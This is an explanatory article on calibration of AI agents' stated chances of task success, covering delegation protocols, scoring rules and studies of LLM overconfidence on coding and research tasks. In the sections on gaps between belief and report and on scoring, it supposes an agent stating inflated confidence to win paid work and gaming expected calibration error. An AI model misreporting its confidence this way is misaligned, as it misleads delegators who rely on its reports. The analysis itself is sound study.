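# How AI agents should state their uncertainty when they negotiate tasks with other agents and with people

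## What does it mean for an agent to be well calibrated about a task?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. People delegate tasks to agents, and agents delegate parts of their tasks to other agents or back to people. The delegator needs to know roughly how likely the worker agent is to succeed, but often has only the worker's own estimate. An agent's stated confidence is the probability of success it reports, in numbers or in words. It is called in-advance confidence if the agent reports it before starting. Much of the theory for judging such reports comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950.

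*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has to fix an error in an authentication service and asks how likely a coding agent is to succeed before she gives it the job. Suppose she asks two agents, and agent A puts its chance of success at 0.8 while agent B puts its own at 0.5. Whether A is the better choice depends on how well each agent's earlier estimates matched its results, and on what each agent stood to gain from giving a high estimate.

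### From announcement to report

Her question is part of a small negotiation. She sends an announcement that describes the fault and what will count as a repair. Each agent that bids for the job states a cost, its confidence, or both. She awards the job to one agent, which executes it and then sends a report that either includes the finished patch or says that it failed.

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, worked out this pattern for networks of processors that share no memory and have no central controller. The processor giving out a task is the manager, and the one taking it on is the contractor. A node can be both, since a contractor may split its task and announce the parts to others. In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic. A manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in a certain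 area), what the bid should contain, and a deadline. A sensor node replies with its position and the names and types of its three sensors, and the manager awards it the task and tells it to use two of them. The contractor may send interim reports as it works, and it normally delivers the results in a final report. Bids are binding, so a node that wins must do the work.

FIPA (2002), a standards body for agent software, kept the pattern almost unchanged and added rejection and confirmation messages. Under its specification, an agent answers a call with a proposal or a refusal, and the manager can accept one proposal, several or none. An agent that cannot complete what it promised sends a failure message.

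In Smith's example, the sensor node's bid lists its equipment but contains no probability. FIPA mentions price and completion time as typical contents of a proposal. Such bids are enough when capability depends on having the right equipment. A list of equipment doesn't show whether a coding agent can fix a particular fault, so newer versions of the protocol have the bidder judge this itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Contract Net to LLM agents with bids that contain an estimated completion time, a confidence and the resources required. *Agora* (2026) computes each bid from a calibrated confidence and a cost that combines money and delay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes open markets where agents and humans bid for advertised tasks and can discuss the specification in ordinary language before anyone commits.

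### Three gaps between the number and the facts

Suppose that agent A gets the job because it stated a 0.8 chance of success, but by the engineer's standards A succeeds at only half of such jobs. A may have believed 0.8 and been mistaken. It may have believed 0.5 and stated 0.8 because high bidders get the work. Or it may have meant, accurately, a 0.8 chance that the patch passes the existing tests, while the engineer took it for the chance that the service stops failing. An agent's beliefs can differ from the truth, its statements can differ from its beliefs, and the listener can misunderstand its statements. Each problem needs a different fix. Better self-knowledge won't stop an agent from exaggerating when it has reason to, and an honest agent that knows its own abilities can still mislead someone who reads "likely" as "almost certain".

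An agent's "belief" here means the estimate it would act on if nothing depended on what it reported. Delegators cannot observe that estimate, only the agent's statements and the outcomes. If an agent repeatedly reports a 0.8 chance of success on tasks but succeeds at only half of them, delegators cannot tell from that record whether it is mistaken or dishonest.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, drew a closely related distinction for weather forecasters. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgment, quality if it matches the weather that follows, and value if it helps someone make a better decision. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, adds that this judgment is the forecaster's best given what they know, so a consistent forecast may still be wrong. Both quality and the usual measures for AI agents compare a statement with the outcome, not with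 the belief behind it.

Tomašev and colleagues also use the term "trust calibration" for trust that matches the worker's real capabilities. This describes the delegator's trust, which can be well calibrated even when the agent is not, if the delegator learns how much to discount the agent's stated confidence.

### Measuring a record of ten tasks

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 0.7 succeed. The engineer can learn very little about A's calibration from one statement. If A says 0.8 and the patch fails, that should happen one time in five even if A is well calibrated. She needs a record of A's statements and a verdict on whether each task succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues note that calibration becomes ill-defined for creative work, where success is a matter of taste.

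This example adds two agents, C and D, to A and B. All four have attempted the same ten tasks, each with a clear verdict, and for simplicity they succeeded on the same five. Five of the ten tasks were easy and five were hard, and the agents succeeded on four of the easy ones and one of the hard ones.

| Agent | Stated on the easy tasks | Stated on the hard tasks | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
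|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's mean stated probability exceeds its actual success rate. A's stated probabilities average 0.8 and its success rate is 0.5, so it is overconfident by 0.3. Kaddour and colleagues found that LLM agents err in this direction.

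Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the absolute difference between the mean stated probability and the success rate in each group, and averages those differences, weighted by group size. C succeeds on four in five of the tasks it gives 0.8 and one in five of those it gives 0.2, so its ECE is 0. The grouping matters because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence figure. An agent that swapped C's numbers, giving 0.2 to the easy tasks and 0.8 to the hard ones, would still average 0.5 and show no overconfidence, but its ECE would be 0.6.

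B is as well calibrated as C but useless for choosing among tasks, because it gives every task the same probability. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random success got a higher probability than a random failure, with ties counting half. The ten tasks yield 25 pairs of a success and a failure. C gives the success the higher probability in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and gives the failure the higher probability in 1, so its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. A and B tie on every pair and score 0.5, the same as guessing.

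AUROC ignores calibration. Glahn (2004), reviewing a book on forecast verification, called this a major deficiency, since poorly calibrated forecasts may score as high as well-calibrated ones. Agent D, for example, ranks the tasks in the same order as C but with inflated numbers, and gets the same AUROC. D has the same overconfidence and ECE as A, but its statements carry the same information as C's, so the engineer can correct them by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.7 as 0.2. Correcting an agent's statements from outside in this way, based on past results, is called recalibration. It can also correct A's average, but it can't make A's statements distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

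The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each success and 0.8² = 0.64 on each failure, for an average of 0.34. B scores 0.25 on every task. C scores 0.04 on eight tasks and 0.64 on two, for an average of 0.16.

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out a standard way to take the score apart:

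```
Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term
```

The calibration error here is ECE with each gap squared before averaging. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. The base-rate term is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A has a calibration error of 0.09 and no resolution, so its score is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. C has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.09, so its score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

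For D the sum is 0.13 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.29, which is worse than B's 0.25. This ranking would mislead anyone who can recalibrate the statements. The refinement score, used in *Calibeating* (2022), avoids this problem. It is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the same statements could reach, which is 0.16 for C and D and 0.25 for A and B.

Ten tasks are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to judge an agent's calibration. An agent whose true success rate matched its stated 0.8 would still succeed on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Calibration also depends on the mix of tasks. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes it as a joint property of the predictions and the events, so a good record on one mix need not carry over to another. If the engineer sends B only the hard tasks, B's 0.5 becomes overconfident by 0.3, even though B has not changed.

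### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

Brier claimed that forecasters could not "game" his score, as *Classifier Calibration* recounts. The proof is short. Let p be the probability that the agent believes and r the one that it reports. Its expected penalty is then:

```
E(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
     = r² − 2pr + p
     = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)
```

The agent's report affects only the first term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. So the agent expects the lowest penalty when it reports exactly what it believes. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is strictly proper because no other report does equally well. An agent that believes 0.5 and reports 0.8 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to its expected penalty, which is the difference between A's score and B's in the table.

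Expected calibration error (ECE) does not always reward an agent for stating its true confidence. If an agent has succeeded at fewer than 80% of the tasks it rated 0.8, it can lower its ECE by also giving 0.8 to a task it is sure it can complete, because that success raises the group's success rate toward 80%.

The proof assumes that the agent's only goal is a good score. If stating a high number also wins paid work, the agent has an incentive to inflate it, and the penalty may be too small to outweigh that incentive.

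### When is the chance good enough to accept?

In Smith's protocol a manager can award the contract as soon as a bid is "satisfactory", and Smith leaves the meaning of that word to the task at hand. With a trustworthy probability p the engineer can define it. Let G be her gain if the task succeeds and L her loss if it fails, both compared with leaving the job undone. On average she comes out ahead if

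```
pG − (1 − p)L > 0,   that is, if   p > L/(G + L)
```

If a working fix is worth $400 to her after the agent's fee, and a bad patch costs her $600 in review and repairs, her threshold is 0.6. Going by A's statements, she accepts all ten tasks and loses $1,000 (5 × $400 − 5 × $600). She accepts nothing from B, whose 0.5 is below her threshold, and breaks even. With C she accepts the five easy tasks and makes $1,000 (4 × $400 − $600). With D she loses $1,000, as she does with A, until she learns to interpret its numbers. She then makes as much as she does with C.

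If the engineer has an alternative worth V, such as doing the job herself, the threshold rises to (L + V)/(G + L). Tomašev and colleagues add the overhead of negotiating, contracting and checking the result, which for small routine jobs can exceed the value of the task. They also list reversibility among the task characteristics that bear on delegation. Damage that is hard to reverse raises L, and therefore the threshold. If a bad patch could wipe a customer database and L were $9,600 instead of $600, she would need a probability above 0.96.

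The same inequality applies to the worker agent, with its own stakes, and if bids are binding the agent should check it before bidding. An agent that loses nothing by failing has a threshold of zero, so it gains by bidding on every task.

### One answer and a whole task

The p in these formulas is the chance that the whole task succeeds. Earlier work on language models mostly concerned single answers, and included P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Kaddour and colleagues extend this to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", which is the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, based on the information available when somebody asks. To fix the authentication error, an agent has to find the cause, edit several files, run commands and interpret test results. Bouchard (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, calls the whole sequence a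 trajectory and points out that errors in intermediate decisions propagate to the final outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's uncertainty jointly over the full trajectory and treats a single answer as a trajectory with one step.

An agent's confidence in each step of a task does not determine the probability that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task needs all twenty of its steps to go right, each step goes right 95% of the time, and the agent states 0.95 at every step. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If a single misreading of the task causes all the errors, they occur together on the same 5% of attempts, and the task succeeds 95% of the time. In the worst case, each step fails on a different 5% of attempts, and the task never succeeds. The agent is perfectly calibrated at every step in all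 three cases. This is why *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that per-step calibration provides only limited information about whether the entire trajectory succeeds.

Researchers on multi-step reasoning have combined step probabilities by multiplying them or by taking the smallest, and *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* mentions both methods. Here they would give 0.36 and 0.95. Neither method accounts for an agent correcting its mistakes. A coding agent that runs the tests, sees them fail and corrects its patch has made a wrong step but can still complete the task, so its real chance of success may be higher than either figure.

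The delegator also cannot wait for the agent's confidence in its last step, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls diagnostically too late. She has to decide whether to award the task before work begins, and may later have to decide whether to let the work continue. The agent has different information at each point, so the right estimate may differ too. An agent can state a 0.8 chance of success after reading the bug report and 0.3 after its first test run and be well calibrated both times, if 80% of the tasks that look like this one at the start succeed and 30% of those that look like this one after the test run do.

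## Do language-model agents know which tasks they can do?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, and Kaddour and colleagues measured how well models predict their success on programming tasks. Before starting, every model in both studies overestimated how often it would succeed. The two studies differ on whether the estimates rank tasks correctly and on how they change once work begins.

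### Short coding problems

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that a model can solve in one reply. They showed each model a problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing a problem after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the problems in separate runs.

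The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Some are reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. Barkan and colleagues switched off the hidden working, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole problem there before giving the estimate it was meant to make in advance.

All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models did not give better estimates. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

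### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their next experiment, Barkan and colleagues presented the problems as paid contracts and offered a model nine of them, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it did not. Earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them. The researchers also told the model in its instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

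The contracts came from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that none had solved. For two models released later, problems that did not fit these groups were replaced. Each model worked through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so it could solve exactly half of the contracts it was offered. Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. The design leaves out the 676 problems that only some models solved, which may well be the hardest to predict.

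GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, with only slight gains in AUROC. The larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than any Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, estimating their chance of success at above 0.5 on average.

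Agent D from the earlier example shows how an agent can earn more without getting better at ranking tasks. D gains a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure, so it breaks even on a task with a 0.5 probability of success. Because D never states a probability below 0.7, it accepts all ten tasks and earns nothing overall. If it learns to accept only tasks for which it states at least 0.8, it takes the five easy ones, succeeds on four and earns $3, while its AUROC stays the same.

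Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given the probabilities they stated, and that the poor results came from the probabilities.

### Does the stated number guide the decision?

That conclusion holds only if the model acts on the number it states. If a model writes "80%" because people tend to answer such questions that way, it might decide what to do on some other basis, and the experiments would then have measured only how it tends to answer.

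Barkan and colleagues answer this objection with the contract data. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to $8, and looked in each group for the threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions of every model. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At its threshold t, a rational agent with wealth w should not care whether it accepts or declines, so its utility u must satisfy

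```
t·u(w + 1) + (1 − t)·u(w − 1) = u(w)
```

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes u at every other level. The resulting curves all rise with wealth, as expected for an agent that prefers more money to less. They also flatten as they rise, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look. The equation can be rearranged as

```
u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t)/t) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))
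```

For any threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, the factor (1 − t)/t is positive, so every step has the same sign as the one before it, and the curve rises whatever the thresholds are. The only evidence for rationality is therefore how consistently the models kept to their thresholds, and this evidence should be discounted a little for two reasons. First, the model gave its number and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the number. Second, a model that accepts nearly every task passes easily, because a very low threshold matches almost all its decisions.

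The flattening shows only that the thresholds were above 0.5, which could have two explanations. A model might believe its chance of success is 0.8 and still hesitate over an even bet because it is averse to risk. It might also state 0.8 but act as though its chance were 0.5, in which case it would hesitate even without risk aversion. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fits either explanation, because its acceptance rate fell sharply while its stated confidence fell only somewhat.

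So the reply shows that stated confidence tracks what the models choose, but not that its level matches what they believe. Asking for the decision in a separate conversation or changing the stakes would be a stronger test. A rational agent's decision threshold should shift by a predictable amount when the stakes change. Whether or not the stated confidence matches what the models believe, it is too high for a delegator's purposes.

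### A hundred larger repairs

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder tasks, picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the worker, made the estimates. Before the attempt, it could read the code and its history but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it read the worker's record so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch without running it.

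Each cell of the table gives the average stated chance of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
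| After | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The gaps between 73% and 35%, 77% and 22%, and 61% and 27% therefore come from estimates the models made when reviewing finished work. Estimates made before starting were about as far off for GPT and Claude and much further off for Gemini, which gave nearly every task close to a 100% chance of success. The models mostly overestimated their success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3.

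For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch. This is surprising because the reviewer has more information, but the evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap heavily. GPT's interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after, while Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four intervals include 0.5, so the results don't rule out guessing either. They don't necessarily conflict with the better-than-chance ranking that Barkan and colleagues found, because a modest ability that is detectable over 1,140 problems can easily go undetected in 100, of which the models solved between 22 and 35.

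If the pattern is real, Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the worker would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

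As probabilities, the agents' estimates were less accurate than their overall success rates, so a delegator with a record of past results would have done better to use those rates. Giving the overall success rate as the estimate for every task would produce a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores that Kaddour and colleagues obtained, across all their prompts and ways of combining estimates from before and after each attempt, were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

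Asking several models does not solve the problem. Before the attempt, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the optimism either. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and each was overconfident about both sets of patches.

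### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, instead of just asking whether the patch was correct. In one task, the patch was an incorrect fix to a search feature of the OpenLibrary website. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

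On average, the new instruction cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Telling a reviewer to find fault could help by lowering its confidence in every patch, which would make any overconfident agent more accurate, or by lowering its confidence in bad patches in particular. GPT's confidence fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and 0.12 on patches that failed, so the instruction only made it less confident overall. Gemini's confidence fell by 0.05 on working patches and 0.18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16. This suggests that those two reviewers were finding faults, though the difference between working and failing patches is not statistically significant for either model.

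Recalibration is a simpler way to lower estimates across the board than a bug-finding prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's ordinary reviews with a standard two-parameter formula, ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They do not say whether they fitted and scored the formula on the same 100 tasks. If they did, 0.01 understates the error on new tasks, because the success rate alone would vary by about five percentage points from one batch of 100 tasks to the next. The formula may also have mostly pulled every estimate towards 35%, which would leave the reviews about as uninformative as agent B's constant 0.5.

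### What happens to confidence during the work

Barkan and colleagues tested agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. It estimated its chance of resolving the issue after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than the repairs. They tested ten models, counting one model twice because it ran with two reasoning settings.

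Contrary to expectation, most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below where it had started. They quickly grew confident about the tasks they would go on to solve, then slowly grew confident about the others. Most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. For four of the ten models, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call.

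In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The fall was almost no help in predicting the outcome, because average confidence in the successful and failing runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than on those that failed (by 0.38). Gemini's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so the doubt may have been informative in some cases. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, ten points too low. When it was shown the finished patches, its estimate was 61%.

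The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups questioned different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, which had chosen the approach and knew what it planned to do next. Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside agent to read an unfinished job, with a prompt that told it to watch for signs of confusion. Unfinished work looks worse to an outside agent than to the one doing it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found agents' confidence too high but useful for ranking, suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. But the tasks and most of the models also differed, and neither group put both questions to the same model about the same runs.

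In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also asked the worker how confident it was, mostly on research questions that take many web searches to answer. They tested five open-weight models, which stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the models succeeded on only 31% of tasks. By the end, confidence had dropped to 65%, still about twice the success rate. AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still under 0.70 nine tenths of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the final step.

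Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction. An agent that is confident about one line of search may drop it three steps later, so its confidence at that point is weak evidence about its final answer. On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and confidence predicted the outcome much better after the last change than before it. But steps after the last change are also nearer the end of the run, which could account for some of the improvement. On another set, Humanity's Last Exam, only 37% of runs contained a detectable change, yet the late jump appeared there too. Changes of direction therefore probably explain only part of the jump.

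Confidence was more informative midway through command-line tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point for the three models that Li and colleagues tested. They suggest that this is because commands, unlike searches, change files and commit the agent to what it has done. At the end of these tasks, AUROC reached 0.79 to 0.87, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished patches. So the type of task can't explain the whole difference. A worker that has run its own code also has information that a reviewer who may only read the code lacks.

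A high AUROC during a run needs careful interpretation. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, notes that confidence can predict success because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is nearly over. In three simulated environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not its confidence, reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. Hathidara then trained a small model to predict its outcomes. It learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A delegator needs to recognise hard tasks when awarding work, but to decide whether to stop a run she needs to know how the current attempt is going, which a single AUROC over many different tasks does not measure.

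### Searching the web and running code

Unlike plain language models, agents use tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how tool use affects a model's confidence. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after being trained to. The tool was web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. To compare the conditions on the same questions, they averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers only over questions it got wrong in all three.

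| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Both differences, measured between no tool and a trained tool, are statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares a few words with the question can be mistaken for support. The agent may also become more confident simply because it has searched.

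This doesn't mean that search makes an agent more overconfident overall. Search also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. Without search, the model's average confidence must have exceeded its success rate by roughly 0.7, while the trained search agent's ECE was 0.53. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less, both figures are close to 0.7. Search does seem to make the remaining errors harder to spot, because the agent reports them with more conviction.

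The two tools were also tested on different subjects. All the search questions were factual and all the interpreter questions were mathematical. Confidence in wrong answers started higher in mathematics, which left more room for it to fall. Even with the interpreter, the model was nearly 90% sure of its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether larger models behave the same way.

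### Newer models and reasoning models

On the SWE-bench tasks, where Barkan and colleagues allowed reasoning, models that reasoned at length before acting judged their chances of success no better than the others and sometimes worse, both in overconfidence and in AUROC. The researchers had expected these models to do better.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models than the earlier studies, including that of Kaddour and colleagues. It covered GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with open weights, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model estimated its chance of completing a command-line task after seeing only the task's description. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 points too high on average, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1,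 but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated than the small models, but much of its advantage comes from being better at the tasks. On TBLite, its estimates averaged about 86%, and those of the two small models about 77% and 80%. Their success rates differed much more, at 73%, 55% and 42% respectively. A model that gives every task the same high estimate becomes less overconfident as it succeeds more often, even if its estimates don't get better at separating the tasks it can do from those it can't. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The contract experiment controls for ability by giving each model a set of tasks of which it can do exactly half, and every model was still overconfident.

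The reverse happens when a strong model takes on work near the limit of what it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for three weeks, using web search, computation and several copies of itself running in parallel. Khaitan and colleagues removed the conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. By the model's own probabilities, it should have settled about 54 of these, but it settled nine.

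The model's estimates averaged 62%, but it succeeded on only 10% of the conjectures, a wider gap than GPT-5.2-Codex showed on software repairs. Part of the gap arose because the model chose conjectures for which its own estimate was high, which tends to select the ones it overestimated most. It also could not give an estimate below 50%. Tasks assigned by someone else would be a fairer test and would probably show a smaller gap.

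The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because it rests on only nine successes. Its standard error is about 0.1 by the usual approximation, and several of the nine were closely related problems that were settled by the same argument. Khaitan and colleagues report that in many of the failures, the model found a plausible way to reduce the conjecture to a smaller problem and treated that reduction as most of a proof. It gave one conjecture 90% for this reason, but the smaller problem turned out to be as hard as the original.

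## How can an agent's estimate of its own success be improved?

The engineer with the faulty authentication service can ask an agent for a numerical estimate of its chances of success, but she can also use other evidence from the agent's model and the list of jobs the agent has already done. She can correct the agent's number with a formula, and the model's developer can train the model to give a better one.

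### Where an estimate can come from

Asking an agent for its chance of success as a number works through any text interface and takes one short reply. Small models may barely vary their answers, though. Hathidara asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, for its chance of completing each of 64 household tasks in a text simulation. With random sampling switched off, it answered 50% at the first step of every task. Larger models vary their answers more but overestimate their chances, and on a long task they also have to foresee obstacles that only appear after work begins.

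A second source is the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, the small unit of text it writes in. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but not every commercial service provides them. An agent can average the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. It can also use P(True), a method introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, which shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability the model gives to "true" as the estimate.

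Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the first option on factual questions in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The averages ranked the answers fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but were far too high (ECE 0.36). When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the final tokens look nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Token probabilities can help predict whether an agent will succeed at a long task, even though they mostly concern how to phrase the next command. In Hathidara's recordings of Qwen2.5-7B in three simulated environments, the average spread of the next-token probabilities predicted success with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the model's stated confidence. After further training, the model became surer of its wording in all three environments, and the signal's AUROC fell below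 0.5, which is worse than chance, in two of them. The signal is also available only once the agent has started work, which is too late for deciding whether to award it the job.

A delegator can estimate an agent's chance of success without access to the model's internals by running the same task several times and counting how often the results match. This is practical for trivia questions, but a single repair in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues could take about 15 minutes. Two working patches can also differ in every line, so someone has to decide what counts as a match. And an agent that misreads the bug report the same way each time will produce matching results that are all wrong. Repeating only the confidence estimate takes much less time. Damani and colleagues averaged several estimates for the same answer, which improved the Brier score slightly. The estimates for most answers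 barely differed, so there was little noise to average away.

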